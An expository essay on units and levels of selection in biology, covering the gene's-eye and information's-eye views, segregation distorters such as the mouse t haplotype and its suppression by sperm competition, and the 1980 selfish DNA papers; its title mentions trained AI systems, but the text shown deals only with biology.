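# Selection on copied information and selection on its carriers: conflicts between replicators and their hosts, in biology and in trained AI systems

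## Genes, organisms and what selection acts on

Natural selection changes a population when some of its members leave more descendants than others and those descendants resemble them. Most explanations in biology describe selection among whole organisms: fast zebras escape predators and leave more young, so zebras become faster. But parents mainly pass on genes, and a gene can become more common even while the animals that carry it do worse. An animal with one copy of a gene ordinarily passes it to about half of its young, but a gene called a segregation distorter is passed to more than half. Distorters often harm the animal as well. The philosopher Okasha writes in *The Units and Levels of Selection* that such a gene spreads even though it is a liability to the organism and to all the other genes in it.

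Suppose that carriers of a distorter raise eight young where other animals raise ten, and that 90% of the carriers' young inherit it. Each copy of the distorter then leaves an average of 7.2 copies in the next generation, while a copy of an ordinary gene in a non-carrier leaves five, because half of the ten young inherit it. The distorter therefore spreads even though its carriers raise a fifth fewer young.

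Something similar could in principle happen wherever a process copies information, including in computer programs and trained AI models. But biologists have measured the clearest cases, and the vocabulary comes from their long argument about what selection acts on.

### The fair half

A chromosome is a long molecule of DNA, and a gene is a stretch of it, typically one that affects how the organism grows or works. A gene's locus is its position on the chromosome. Alleles are versions of a gene that can occupy the same locus, and they compete in the sense that a chromosome with one allele there does not have the other. Most animals have two sets of chromosomes, one from each parent, and so two copies of most genes. An animal is a heterozygote for a gene if its two copies differ. An organism's genome is all of its DNA, and its phenotype is its visible or measurable traits.

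Eggs and sperm carry only one set of chromosomes. In meiosis, the cell division that produces them, paired chromosomes first swap segments (recombination), and then each egg or sperm receives one chromosome from each pair. Each of a heterozygote's two alleles therefore has a one-half chance of reaching any given offspring.

This fair half ties an allele's success to that of the animal carrying it. Suppose a rare allele cuts its carriers' offspring by a fraction s, and a share k of the remaining offspring inherit it. Relative to an ordinary allele, it multiplies by 2k(1 − s) each generation, so it spreads if that factor is above 1. Under fair transmission, k is one half and the factor is 1 − s, so an allele that only harms its carriers must decline. The distorter in the example has k = 0.9 and s = 0.2, so its factor is 1.44 and it spreads. Biologists call transmission above one half "drive".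 A selfish genetic element is a stretch of DNA that raises its own transmission at the expense of the other genes in the genome, with no benefit or a net cost to the organism.

### The gene's-eye view

Gene-centred explanations of evolution grew out of a dispute over what adaptations are for. In the mid-twentieth century, many biologists explained animal behaviour by its benefit to the species. Konrad Lorenz, who won a Nobel Prize for his studies of behaviour, did so routinely. In *A Package of Information*, the American biologist George Williams (1996) recalls a lecture in which the termite specialist Alfred Emerson explained that we grow old and die to make room for our successors. Williams, who thought he would be better off selling insurance if this was biology, saw no way to reconcile Emerson's explanation with natural selection.

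Williams objected to the mechanism that "good of the species" explanations require. If natural selection produced a trait for the good of the species, it must have acted among species, with some surviving while others went extinct. In *Adaptation and Natural Selection* (1966), he allowed that selection among groups can happen but held that it is usually weak, because groups turn over much more slowly than the individuals in them and selection among individuals therefore outweighs it.

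The same book proposed that, over the long run, selection acts on genes. A body lasts one lifetime, and sexual reproduction breaks up its combination of genes, but a short stretch of DNA can pass intact through many generations, which gives selection time to change how common it is. Williams built this into his definition of a gene as any hereditary information that selection favours or disfavours at several times the rate at which the information itself changes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Replication and Reproduction* (2001) points out that this definition does not require DNA.

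William Hamilton had meanwhile used the same way of thinking to solve a problem that had puzzled Darwin. Worker ants and bees are sterile and spend their lives helping the queen to breed. How could selection favour an animal that leaves no young? Hamilton's answer, published in 1964, was to stop asking whether the trait helps the animal that has it and to ask whether the gene behind the trait becomes more common. Relatives share genes, so a gene that makes an animal help its relatives may be helping copies of itself. If the helper gives up c offspring, the recipient gains b, and r measures how closely the two are related, then the gene spreads when

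rb > c

This is Hamilton's rule. Between full siblings r is one half, so the recipient has to gain more than two offspring for each one the helper gives up. The rule depends on inclusive fitness, which is the sum of effects on the animal's own reproduction and on its relatives' reproduction, each weighted by relatedness. Such altruism is a second way for a gene to spread while lowering its bearer's own number of offspring, and it doesn't require drive.

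Richard Dawkins put these ideas together in *The Selfish Gene* (1976). He described bodies as vehicles that genes have built, and argued that genes last because they are long-lived (in the form of copies), fecund and accurately copied. He called genes "selfish" because alleles at one locus can gain only at each other's expense, whatever the bodies around them are doing, and not because genes have motives. In the same book he generalised from genes to replicators, which can include other copied things, and in *The Extended Phenotype* (1982) he widened the term to anything that gets copied. He called a replicator active if it influences its own chances of being copied, and only active replicators matter for selection. With that condition included, a replicator is anything that exists in copies and whose structure affects how many more are made, such as a stretch of DNA or a chain letter.

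A replicator's carrier is the larger system that contains it and that it acts on. Dawkins called this a vehicle. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Units and Levels of Selection*, a swift deer is the vehicle and the genes that make it swift are the replicators. Dawkins later said he had coined the word "not to praise it but to bury it", because he thought adaptations exist for the good of replicators and a theory of selection could do without vehicles.

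The philosopher David Hull thought the vehicle's role was essential but objected to the word. From 1980 he wrote instead of interactors, which are things that interact with their surroundings in ways that make some replicators more common than others. Unlike a vehicle, an interactor need not contain replicators that direct its growth, so DNA itself can be one. When a distorter spreads, the property that matters belongs to the stretch of DNA rather than to the animal, so the distorter is both replicator and interactor.

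Selection can also occur without replicators in the strict sense. The geneticist Richard Lewontin's 1970 formulation requires only heritable variation in fitness. If large parents tend to have fairly large young, and large animals leave more offspring, average body size will increase even though no parent's exact size is copied. The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith therefore treats replicators as a special case of Lewontin's formulation, in which offspring resemble their parents almost perfectly. Genes meet this condition, but other candidates have to be judged case by case.

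### The information's-eye view

Williams came to think that Dawkins had drawn the right distinction but had not taken it far enough. In *Natural Selection: Domains, Levels, and Challenges* (1992), he argues that evolutionary biologists move between two domains, matter and information, without noticing. Matter has mass, charge and length, while information has bytes, redundancy and fidelity, and neither set of properties applies to the other domain. Williams places the gene in the domain of information, calling it "a package of information, not an object", and treats the DNA molecule as the medium that holds it. He compares the gene with *Don Quixote*, which is the same book on paper, on tape or read aloud.

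Williams holds that levels of selection should be compared only within the same domain, either information or matter. He therefore considers it a muddle to ask whether selection acts on the gene or the individual if "gene" means information and "individual" means a body. In the domain of information, he finds only two levels of selection in a sexual population: single genes and whole gene pools. The domain of matter has more, including individuals, families and insect colonies. Two ant colonies may compete as colonies, but the lasting record of the contest is a change in gene frequencies.

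"Information's-eye view" is a reasonable name for explaining evolution by asking which pieces of copied information leave more copies, whatever they are stored in. The phrase is not an established term in biology or philosophy. It describes the gene's-eye view without the requirement that the information be stored in DNA. Williams's 1966 definition already allowed this broader view, and Dawkins's idea of the meme, a unit of culture that spreads by copying, depends on it.

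Biologists use the word "gene" in two ways. Dawkins wrote that the selfish gene is "all replicas of a particular bit of DNA", wherever in the world they are. Other writers speak of genes as parts of organisms, which a thing scattered across the world cannot be. In *The Strategic Gene*, the biologist David Haig (2012) traces much of the dispute over what selection acts on to this double use. A gene token, or material gene, is one physical stretch of DNA in one cell. A gene type, or informational gene, is the sequence that many tokens share.

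Haig then argues that neither gene tokens nor gene types are quite what a gene-centred biologist needs. If adaptations served the type, a gene that had spread to every member of a species should make them all kind to one another, which does not happen. Okasha (2020), in *Review of From Darwin to Derrida by David Haig*, explains that this is because every new gene begins as a single mutation. Its copies at first meet only in the cells of one body or in the bodies of close relatives, and it must spread under those conditions or disappear. Haig therefore defines a strategic gene as the tokens that cause an effect together with the tokens of the same type that benefit from it.

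Haig illustrates this with mice huddling on a cold night. A mouse burns fat to make heat, which also warms its neighbours. If the neighbours are strangers, the warmth helps a random sample of the population's genes, so the genes that produced it gain nothing over their rivals by warming them. If the neighbours are littermates, some of them carry copies of those same genes, and the warmth helps those copies. The strategic gene is confined to one mouse in the first case and extends across several in the second. How far a gene's effects on its own copies reach therefore depends on where the physical copies are, not only on the information they contain. Okasha judges the three-way distinction a major philosophical advance. The distinction also limits what one can infer from the fact that two things contain the same information.

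### A perspective and a process

"Selection acts on genes" can mean two different things, and a good deal of the argument since 1976 comes from running them together.

The claim that selection acts on genes can mean two things. The first is that one can always describe selection from the gene's side. When fast zebras leave more young, genes for speed become more common, and selection through kin or among groups also makes the favoured genes more common. In this sense, the gene's-eye view is a perspective on events that may have their causes at any level. The second is that genes inside one organism sometimes compete with each other, and some leave more copies than others. This is a process that happens in some organisms and not in others, and evidence can show which.

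Okasha separates the two by asking whether the genes within a single organism differ in fitness. In the fast zebra, both alleles at any locus gain equally from its escape, so all the selection is at the level of the zebra or above. In the animal with the distorter, the alleles differ in fitness because, of its eight young, 7.2 on average inherit the distorter and 0.8 inherit the rival allele. Okasha reserves the term "genic selection" for such cases and regards them as relatively infrequent, while changes in gene frequency are everywhere.

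The distinction also splits the earlier calculation into two factors. The first is within-carrier selection, the competition among the parts inside one carrier, where the distorter gets 1.8 times its fair share. The second is between-carrier selection, the competition among whole carriers, where the distorter's success is multiplied by 0.8 because the animals that have it raise fewer young. Multiplying the two gives the earlier figure of 1.44. If the distorter had reduced the number of young by more than about 44 per cent, the product would have been less than 1 and the distorter would have become rarer.

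Dawkins himself moved from one meaning to the other. *The Selfish Gene* presented the gene, rather than the organism, as the true unit of selection. *The Extended Phenotype* presented genes and organisms as two valid ways of seeing the same facts. On the later account, shared with Hull, asking "gene or organism?" is a category mistake because it sets a replicator against an interactor, whereas "organism or group?" compares two interactors and has an empirical answer. Okasha finds this compelling as far as it goes but sees a difficulty with segregation distorters, which were part of Dawkins's original evidence. If the two views were equivalent, an advantage to the organism should explain these genes, but none can, and they make sense only if genes are sometimes interactors too. He also thinks that *The Selfish Gene* drew a conclusion about selection from facts about inheritance, since the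 accurate copying of DNA explains what parents pass on but not which differences determined who survived.

Still, according to the review *Selfish genetic elements*, thinking of evolution as competition among replicators made it easier to recognise that genes in the same body can have different fates.

### When two genes in one body conflict

Competition inside the body turns out to be only one source of conflict. The biologists Andy Gardner and Francisco Úbeda proposed a more general definition in 2017. Take some change in the organism, such as a little more generosity to its siblings. For every individual whom the change affects, including the organism itself, multiply the effect on that individual's reproduction by the gene's relatedness to it, and add up the results. The total, ΔH, is the change in the gene's inclusive fitness. For a single act of altruism it comes to rb − c, which is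 Hamilton's rule again. Two genes a and b in the same genome conflict when the same change gives

ΔHₐ > 0 and ΔH_b < 0

Selection then favours variants of a that push the trait in one direction and variants of b that push it in the other. Gardner and Úbeda describe genes as having "agendas", though they state explicitly that a piece of nucleic acid has none. The word is shorthand for the kind of sequence that accumulates over generations.

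They sort the possible disagreements between two genes in an organism into three kinds. In an origin conflict, the genes differ in their relatedness to the organism's relatives other than its descendants, because they came from different places. For example, a gene that must have come from the mother is more closely related to her other children than a gene that may have come from either parent. In a destination conflict, the genes differ in their relatedness to the organism's descendants. A distorter differs from its rival allele in this way, and a gene on a male mammal's X chromosome, which only his daughters inherit, differs from most of his other genes. In a situation conflict, the genes differ in the effect that a change can be expected to have on reproduction, because they tend to be in different circumstances. A gene on the X chromosome, for instance, is in a female more often than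 in a male, so an ornament that attracts mates only for males benefits it less on average than it benefits most other genes.

Gardner and Úbeda object to definitions that equate conflict with selection inside the organism. Genes inherited from the mother and from the father are both passed on fairly, and neither displaces the other within the body, yet they can pull a trait in opposite directions. This seems right, and it means that Okasha's test misses some conflicts. Conflict also need not harm the organism. The individual's optimum is the average of the optima for its maternal and paternal genes, and harm arises when one side prevails or the two escalate against each other.

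Animals look well put together despite so many possible conflicts. *Genetic conflicts and the case for licensed anthropomorphizing* describes the genome as an extraordinary unit of cooperation, so dependable that biologists take it for granted. This cooperation persists partly because a gene that harms the organism for its own gain also harms nearly every other gene in the genome, so selection favours suppressors, which are genes elsewhere in the genome that stop it. In *Adaptation is maintained by the parliament of genes*, Scott and West (2019) found that selection pushes selfish elements towards larger effects on the individual, and that elements with larger effects are more likely to be suppressed, and sooner. The majority interest in the genome generally prevailed over small groups of genes, whatever the size of the genome or the rate of mutation. Scott and West concluded that even considerable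 potential for conflict will often have negligible impact on the individual. There can be exceptions, and a selfish element can do a lot of damage before a suppressor arises.

### Bookkeeping and causes

The best-known objection to the gene's-eye view is that it confuses bookkeeping with causation. The palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould pressed this objection for decades, and Ernst Mayr made a related point. On this view, selection acts on whole organisms, which live or die as units, and the resulting changes in gene frequencies record selection's effects but don't cause them.

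Haig grants that in any one generation entire genomes succeed or fail together, so one cannot credit the result to a particular gene. But recombination reshuffles genomes, so over many generations each short stretch of DNA appears in many different genetic backgrounds, and its average effect across them determines whether it lasts. That effect is always a difference from some alternative. Alfred Sturtevant wrote in 1915 that a gene for pink eyes is one that distinguishes a pink-eyed fly from a normal one; many other genes help make the eye.

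Haig also argues that the ledger cannot be a mere record, because evolution needs heritable causes of differences in fitness, and genes are the usual ones. Birth weight could be heritable and heavier babies could survive better, but only because mothers in good conditions have babies that are both heavier and healthier, whatever their genes. If so, birth weight would not evolve, although an observer who looked only at organisms and their traits would expect babies to get heavier.

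This shows that genes are part of the causal explanation, but not that every case of selection can be completely explained at the level of genes. Some philosophers, including Philip Kitcher, Kim Sterelny and Kenneth Waters, have defended a view close to that stronger claim. They call it genic pluralism, and they claim that one can give an independent causal account of any selection process in terms of genes. Lloyd (2005), in *Why the Gene Will Not Return*, calls this and their other central claims defective. She also disputes Sterelny and Kitcher's claim that there are no interactors for selection to act on.

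The bookkeeping objection has considerable force for the zebras, where genes for speed spread because the zebras carrying them escape, but very little for the distorter. Its carriers raise eight young while non-carriers raise ten, so if we counted only organisms' offspring, we would predict that the gene will disappear. It spreads because of something it does inside the carrier, so the change in gene frequency has a cause at the level of the gene.

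### What "information" means here

Another objection to calling a gene information is that the word has no agreed meaning in biology. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Biological Information* (2007) begins with the sense that Claude Shannon introduced in 1948 for communication engineering. In this sense, one thing carries information about another if you can predict the state of the second from the first. Smoke carries information about fire, and tree rings carry information about past weather. This sense is exact and uncontroversial, but it gives genes no special standing, because temperature and nutrition also predict how an animal will turn out. Critics call this the parity thesis. They argue that genes and other causes are both indispensable to development, and that informational language makes it tempting to treat the other causes as background.

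Biologists often seem to mean something richer, an instruction that an organism can fail to carry out. Thalidomide damaged the limbs of unborn children in the 1960s without altering their genes, and it is natural to say that the instructions were there but were carried out wrongly. The sense in which smoke carries information about fire does not allow for this kind of error. Several philosophers have tried to ground the richer sense in the history of selection, much as one might say that a heart is for pumping because pumping is why hearts persisted. But a function is not enough to make something a message, since legs are for walking and do not represent walking. Godfrey-Smith and Paul Griffiths accept a narrow version in which genes code for the order of amino acids in a protein, by a regular mapping from one kind of molecule to another, but not for whole bodies or behaviour.

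The information's-eye view assumes less than a theory on which genes carry instructions. Carl Bergstrom and Martin Rosvall point out that DNA has the features an engineer would want in a channel for sending messages between generations. It can hold any sequence, stores it compactly and stably, and is copied with very few errors. Biologists can establish all this without deciding what the sequences mean. A pattern counts as a replicator if it persists through copying and differences in it affect the number of copies.

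James Griesemer, a philosopher of biology, has pointed out a drawback of such a thin notion. A theory general enough to cover genes, culture and computer files has to leave out the copying machinery, so it cannot explain why any particular copy appears. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares this to a photocopier: people look at the text on the page and ignore the machine, "even if it does all the work". Every copy of a gene depends on elaborate molecular machinery, and a distorter gains by interfering with a particular step in the making of eggs or sperm. To show that a piece of information is spreading at its carrier's expense, one therefore has to say what copies it and how a difference in its content changes the number of copies.

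## The mouse t haplotype, which disables rival sperm

The t haplotype is a segregation distorter in house mice, and biologists can explain almost molecule by molecule how it gains copies. A haplotype is a set of neighbouring alleles that are inherited together. The t haplotype is a variant of about a third of chromosome 17, some 40 million DNA letters long. Geneticists discovered it in 1927, and it is probably about two million years old. Most mice have two ordinary versions of the region (+/+), while carriers have one ordinary version and one t (+/t). Carrier females pass t to the usual half of their offspring, but carrier males pass it to about 90%.

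Biologists call this kind of advantage meiotic drive. A meiotic driver stays at its own locus and gains by keeping the rival chromosome out of the next generation, whereas some other selfish elements copy themselves to new places in the genome. *The evolutionary genomics of meiotic drive* (Presgraves, Dawe and colleagues, 2026) describes several ways in which this happens. Only one of the four products of a female meiosis becomes an egg. A maize chromosome called Ab10 reaches 70 to 83% of a plant's offspring because the dividing cell pulls it towards the egg's side more often. Some fungal drivers kill the spores that lack them. Drivers that act in males, including t, disable rival sperm.

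### Poison and antidote

Developing sperm cells stay joined by bridges of cytoplasm, so proteins from one cell can spread to its neighbours. Several genes in the t region, called distorters, switch on early, before meiosis has separated the two versions of chromosome 17. Their products reach all of the male's sperm and disrupt the signals that control the tail. Another gene in the region, the responder, makes its protein later, when each cell has only one version of the chromosome. This protein, an altered form of an enzyme that helps control the tail, stays in the cell that made it and partly restores swimming there. Sperm with the ordinary chromosome lack this protein, so they remain impaired.

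A carrier male makes equal numbers of sperm with and without the t haplotype. The sperm without it survive, but *Bypassing Mendel's First Law*, a review of biased inheritance in mammals, describes them as swimming vigorously while making little forward progress.

Amaral and Herrmann (2021), in *RAC1 controls progressive movement and competitiveness of mammalian spermatozoa*, tested this explanation on single sperm. The known distorters all regulate a family of proteins that act as molecular switches. One of these proteins, RAC1, was more active than normal in carriers' sperm, and more active still in sperm from males with two copies of t. Amaral and Herrmann drew individual sperm from carriers into a fine pipette, sorted them by how directly they swam, and genotyped more than 100 of each kind. Most of the direct swimmers had t, and most of the poor swimmers had the ordinary chromosome. Half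 an hour in a low dose of a drug that inhibits RAC1 removed the difference, because the ordinary sperm then swam properly. Overactive RAC1 therefore very likely causes their handicap.

Sperm with t outswim the other sperm of the same male, but according to *The Nucleoside Diphosphate Kinase Gene Nme3 Acts as Quantitative Trait Locus* they are no better than the sperm of +/+ males. They may be worse. In *A meiotic driver alters sperm form and function in house mice*, Winkler and Lindholm (2022) measured the fastest quarter of carriers' sperm, most of which should have t, and disputed the usual view that the antidote leaves t sperm unharmed.

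Parts of the system can also act on other chromosomes. In *Female- or male-biased offspring generated by targeted distortion of sex chromosome transmission*, Bauer, Koch and colleagues (2025) used a component to bias which sex chromosome mice pass on, skewing their offspring towards either sex.

### What t costs, and how common it should be

Most versions of t include a recessive lethal mutation, which kills embryos with two copies but not those with one. Geneticists know of at least 16 variants of t with different lethal mutations. Mice that inherit two different variants can survive, but the males are sterile because their sperm barely move.

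Lindholm, Musolf and colleagues (2013), in *Mate choice for genetic compatibility in the house mouse*, measured the drive and the harm in descendants of wild mice from a barn near Zurich. When carrier males mated with +/+ females, 89.7% of 175 offspring inherited t. In the reverse cross, 51.8% of 203 did. When both parents were carriers, litters were about 40% smaller, roughly four pups instead of seven. Scars in the mothers' wombs showed that these females had started with as many embryos as the others, so the missing pups had died before birth.

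From these facts one can work out how common t should become. Suppose that mice mate at random, that a share H of adults of each sex are carriers, and that a carrier male passes t to a fraction m of his offspring. Then a share mH of the successful sperm have t, and so do a share H/2 of the eggs. The share of embryos with two copies is

mH × H/2 = mH²/2

and all of these die. The share with exactly one copy is mH + H/2 − mH². The population settles when carriers make up the same share of the surviving young as they did of the parents:

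(mH + H/2 − mH²) / (1 − mH²/2) = H

Dividing by H and rearranging gives H² − 2H + 2 − 1/m = 0, and the solution between 0 and 1 is

H = 1 − √(m(1 − m))/m

With m = 0.9, H is two thirds. Each carrier has one t among its two copies of the region, so the allele frequency is one third. The share of embryos that die in each generation is 0.9 × (2/3)²/2, or 20%.

While t is rare, carriers hardly ever mate with each other, so few embryos die. The number of copies grows by a factor of 0.9 + 0.5 = 1.4 per generation, because carrier males pass t to 90% of their offspring and carrier females pass it to 50%. As carriers become common, more of them mate with each other, and the deaths eventually cancel the gain. Stronger drive makes the outcome worse for the mice. If carrier males passed t to 99% of their offspring, as some do, about 90% of adults would be carriers and 40% of embryos would die.

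### Why wild mice have so little of it

Wild populations are far from this equilibrium. *Polyandry and the Decrease of a Selfish Genetic Element* (Manser, Lindholm and colleagues, 2011) reports that surveys usually find t allele frequencies between 0.05 and 0.15, which means that 10 to 30% of mice are carriers. Biologists have known about the mismatch for more than half a century and call it the t frequency paradox.

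Ardlie and Silver (1996), in *Low frequency of mouse t haplotypes in wild populations*, tested whether t drives less strongly in the wild. They found average transmission of 90% in litters from wild-caught pregnant females and from wild mice bred in the laboratory. Three litters had unusually few pups with t, and all three had more than one father. Another field study, *Mendelian inheritance of t haplotypes in house mouse*, reported weaker transmission. It suggested that some males had incomplete versions of t, and that sperm from +/+ males had diluted the effect in litters with several fathers. The second explanation fits Ardlie and Silver's three litters and doesn't require the drive itself to be weak.

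Lewontin proposed in 1962 that selection among small breeding groups keeps t rare. Chance can eliminate t from a small group, and groups with too much of it may die out. But t tends to be rarer in large populations than in small ones, which is the opposite of what this explanation predicts, and mice in the Zurich barn moved about too freely to form isolated groups. Carriers there were not generally weak either. Carrier females outlived +/+ females, and carrier and +/+ males survived equally well.

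Females might also avoid carrier males. In laboratory tests by Sarah Lenington and her colleagues, carrier females spent more time near the scent of +/+ males. The paternity records from the barn gave this some support: carrier males had sired 34% of the pups of carrier females, compared with 64% of the pups of +/+ females. Much of that gap arises because embryos with two copies of t die before they can be counted. After Lindholm and colleagues corrected for these deaths, the figure for carrier females rose to 46% and the difference was barely significant. In later experiments, researchers watched the mice mate and found no discrimination against carriers, so mate choice is probably not the main cause.

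Sperm competition has much better support. Female house mice often mate with several males in one fertile period (polyandry), so the males' sperm compete. The t haplotype disables nearly half of a carrier male's sperm. If that were his only disadvantage, he would father more than a third of a litter shared with a +/+ male, but in laboratory trials carriers fathered only about 11%. This suggests that the t sperm are impaired too.

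Manser, König and Lindholm (2020), in *Polyandry blocks gene drive in a wild house mouse population*, followed the barn mice for four and a half years. Of 682 litters, 47% had more than one father. Allowing for matings that produced no pups, they estimated that in 61% of cases the mother had mated with several males. Carriers and +/+ males did equally well when they were a litter's only father, but the carriers' success fell more steeply as competition increased. In 2004 and 2005, more than half of the adult males in the barn were carriers. Between 2006 and 2010, only 11.8% of 3,126 newborn pups were carriers, whereas the model without polyandry predicts 66%.

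A short calculation shows how polyandry can stop t from spreading. Suppose that t is rare, that 61% of females mate with two males and that the rest mate with one. The average male then fathers 0.39 unshared litters and half of each of 1.22 shared litters, for a total of one litter. A carrier fathers only 11.3% of each shared litter, so his total is about 0.53. Polyandry therefore lowers the growth factor for t from 1.4 to 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.53, or about 0.98. The haplotype still reaches 90% of a carrier male's offspring, but he has only about half as many as the average male, so it slowly declines.

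The full model predicts that t will die out if the polyandry rate exceeds 58%, but the 95% confidence interval for that threshold is 52 to 74%. The interval for the barn's estimated polyandry rate, 56 to 66%, falls within that range, so the data support a low frequency of t more firmly than eventual extinction. The model could also explain why the frequency of t varies so much between populations. A carrier's handicap is greatest when t is rare, because nearly all his competitors are then +/+ males, so small differences in mating habits near the threshold can determine whether t persists. Polyandry also increased with population density in the barn, which would help explain why t is rarer in dense populations.

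Dispersal may also have contributed. Young carriers were more likely than other mice to leave the barn, and experiments have confirmed this tendency. Runge, Kokko and Lindholm (2022), in *Selfish migrants*, simulated mice in 49 habitat patches and allowed genes for dispersal to evolve on both versions of the chromosome. Selection consistently favored versions of t that made their carriers leave, especially those that made them leave crowded patches. A carrier that leaves gets away from other carriers, with whom it would lose embryos, and often from intense sperm competition. Emigration can lower the frequency of t in one barn, but unless most emigrants die, it only moves t elsewhere. It therefore explains low frequencies across the species less well than sperm competition does.

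### The parliament of genes

Genes on other chromosomes gain nothing from the drive. A gene on chromosome 5, for example, enters t sperm and ordinary sperm equally often, so its transmission does not depend on which kind succeeds. But copies of it are lost whenever an embryo with two copies of t dies. A mutation on chromosome 5 that restored fair transmission in carrier males would reduce this loss. If such a male mated with a carrier female, 25% of their embryos would have two copies of t instead of 45%, and 75% would survive instead of 55%. Selection therefore favours the mutation. A mutation that made the ordinary chromosome 17 resistant would gain even more directly, because t displaces that chromosome. Selection can favour suppressors close to a driver as well as on other chromosomes (Veller, 2022, *Mendel's First Law*).

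The biologist Egbert Leigh generalized this in his 1971 book *Adaptation and Diversity*. Mutations at very many loci can suppress a selfish element, while only a few loci benefit from it. He compared the genome to a parliament in which the majority overrules a small cabal.

Scott and West's model gives conditions under which the argument works. In it, an element increases its own transmission by pushing a trait, such as offspring sex ratio, away from the value that is best for the organism. A suppressor spreads if it reduces the organism's fitness less than the distortion does. Weak distorters can therefore escape suppression, but selection tends to strengthen them until suppressors can spread.

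New distorters keep arising, so Scott and West also calculated how much distortion remains on average over long periods. Let k be the distortion that an unsuppressed element causes and θ the fraction of loci that benefit from it. If distorters and suppressors arise at the same rate per locus, and suppressors are worth their cost, the average is approximately

kθ/(1 − θ)

The X chromosomes and the genes outside the nucleus in human females would together benefit from an excess of daughters. Their estimated θ is about 0.04, so the average distortion is only about 4% of k.

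Scott and West exclude drivers that gain by disabling rival sperm, as the t haplotype does, because such drivers benefit from the disabled sperm and not from any change in the animal's traits. If a new version of t did less harm to its carriers and drove just as well, selection would favour it both at t and in the rest of the genome. Scott and West's result therefore does not predict what happens to t.

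Fruit flies provide the best examples of genes that suppress sperm-disabling drivers. In *Drosophila simulans*, a gene called *Dox* on the X chromosome disrupts sperm that carry a Y, so more than 80% of a male's offspring are daughters. *Nmy*, a rearranged copy of *Dox* on another chromosome, restores the normal sex ratio by making small RNA molecules that match the sequence of *Dox* and silence it. In the related species *Drosophila melanogaster*, a driver called Segregation Distorter destroys sperm whose chromosome has a particular repeated sequence. A population could resist it by losing the sequence or by evolving suppressors elsewhere in the genome. Chang, Handler and colleagues (2025), in *Pervasive suppressors halt the spread of selfish Segregation Distorter*, surveyed 90 strains from a natural population and found that suppressors were widespread.

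Researchers have searched hard for genes that suppress t in wild mice and found almost none, although suppressors have been reported in laboratory strains. The closest thing to suppression in the Zurich mice is a modest effect of the mother. When both parents were carriers, 79% of the pups inherited t rather than the expected 91%, possibly because eggs with t are less likely to be fertilized by sperm with t.

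Manser and colleagues suggested in 2011 that suppressors may never have been needed, because sperm competition was already keeping t rare. This is plausible, since a suppressor would often save embryos at the predicted equilibrium, where 44% of matings would be between two carriers, but would seldom make a difference with 12% carriers, where little more than 1% of matings would be.

Mating with several males makes a female's eggs less likely to be fertilised by t sperm, but the barn data do not support the idea that polyandry evolved as a defence against t. Carrier females were no more polyandrous than others, and polyandry showed almost no heritability, though there were so few matings between carriers that the study could easily have missed a small effect. In these mice, the main restraint on t looks more like a by-product of mating habits than a defence evolved by the rest of the genome.

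### Recombination and the price of avoiding it

Even where no suppressor exists, fair meiosis ties the success of most alleles to that of their carriers. Recombination also reshuffles the genome, so only the few genes close to a driver share its advantage for long. If the whole genome passed to offspring as a single block, every gene in a block with a driver would share that advantage.

Recombination poses a more immediate problem for a driver made of several parts, because the parts must be inherited together to drive. If t exchanged segments freely with the ordinary chromosome, some of the resulting chromosomes would have distorters but no responder. Sperm with such a chromosome would have no protection from the distorters, so geneticists call it a suicide chromosome. Other chromosomes would have only the responder, which protects sperm against t but doesn't disable rivals.

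Inversions, which are stretches of chromosome that have broken out and rejoined the wrong way round, prevent this. An inversion largely stops recombination between the two copies of the chromosome in animals with one inverted and one normal copy. Older studies describe four inversions in t, while Presgraves and colleagues count five. Once a chromosome drives, selection favours inversions that keep its parts together, and drivers in maize, fruit flies and fungi have acquired them too. Inversions may also bring in genes that strengthen the drive. *Disruption of small RNAs and mechanistic variation in Segregation Distorter* (2026) finds that two versions of the fruit-fly driver work in partly different ways and suggests that their inversions link different enhancing genes to the same core gene.

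This protection also harms t, because selection removes harmful mutations less effectively without recombination. A bad mutation in t stays attached to the drive genes and spreads with them. Kelemen and Vicoso (2017), in *Complex History and Differentiation Patterns of the t-Haplotype, a Mouse Meiotic Driver*, found that t has an excess of mutations that alter proteins. The excess was smaller in stretches that had recently exchanged DNA with the ordinary chromosome, so rare recombination may repair some of the damage. This accumulated damage includes the lethal mutations that, in the simple model, keep the share of adults carrying t at two thirds.

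A driver without these harmful effects would spread until every member of the species had two copies. Every sperm would then carry it, leaving no rivals to disable, so a breeding experiment within the species would detect nothing unusual. The best-known drivers may therefore be an unrepresentative sample, weighted towards those that, like t, stopped spreading partway. Presgraves and colleagues argue that drive is more common than the known cases imply, and propose searching genome sequences for traces of past drivers.

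## P elements in fruit flies, and engineered gene drives

The t haplotype stays in one place on chromosome 17 and gains by disabling sperm that lack it. Transposable elements, which are stretches of DNA that can move or copy themselves to new sites, gain more directly, by adding copies of themselves to the genome. Some consist of little more than one gene, for an enzyme that recognises the element's two ends and inserts the element elsewhere. Barbara McClintock discovered transposable elements in maize in the mid-twentieth century and won a Nobel Prize for the discovery in 1983.

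Retrotransposons, the most common type of transposable element in the human genome, spread through RNA. The cell transcribes the element into RNA, an enzyme encoded by the element copies the RNA back into DNA at a new site, and the original stays where it was. DNA transposons instead cut themselves out and reinsert elsewhere. This can still increase the number of copies, because a cell duplicates its DNA before it divides. When an element leaves one of the duplicates, the cell often repairs the gap by copying the other, which still has the element. The genome then has one copy at the old site and one at the new.

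### The selfish DNA papers of 1980

By the 1970s biologists knew that many genomes contain far more DNA than seems necessary to build the organism. Some salamanders have genomes more than ten times the size of the human genome. Most explanations assumed that the extra DNA must do something for the organism. In 1980 two papers in *Nature*, one by Ford Doolittle and Carmen Sapienza and the other by Leslie Orgel and Francis Crick, argued that much of it might do nothing.

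A sequence that makes additional copies of itself will become more common in a genome than sequences that don't. If each copy does little harm, selection among organisms removes copies more slowly than transposition adds them. The element therefore persists, and we don't need a benefit to the organism to explain why. Orgel and Crick compared such DNA to a parasite that does its host little harm. Doolittle and Sapienza also saw no need to suppose that elements persist because the mutations they cause help species to evolve. Selection cannot preserve something for a benefit that has yet to arrive, and Williams objected to "good of the species" explanations on similar grounds.

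Replies followed within months. Thomas Cavalier-Smith argued that the amount of DNA affects the size of the nucleus, and through it the size and growth rate of the cell. Selection might then favour a large genome whatever sequences it contains. Gabriel Dover objected that repeated sequences can also multiply through accidents in how cells copy and repair DNA, regardless of their content. He suggested such DNA might be "ignorant" rather than selfish.

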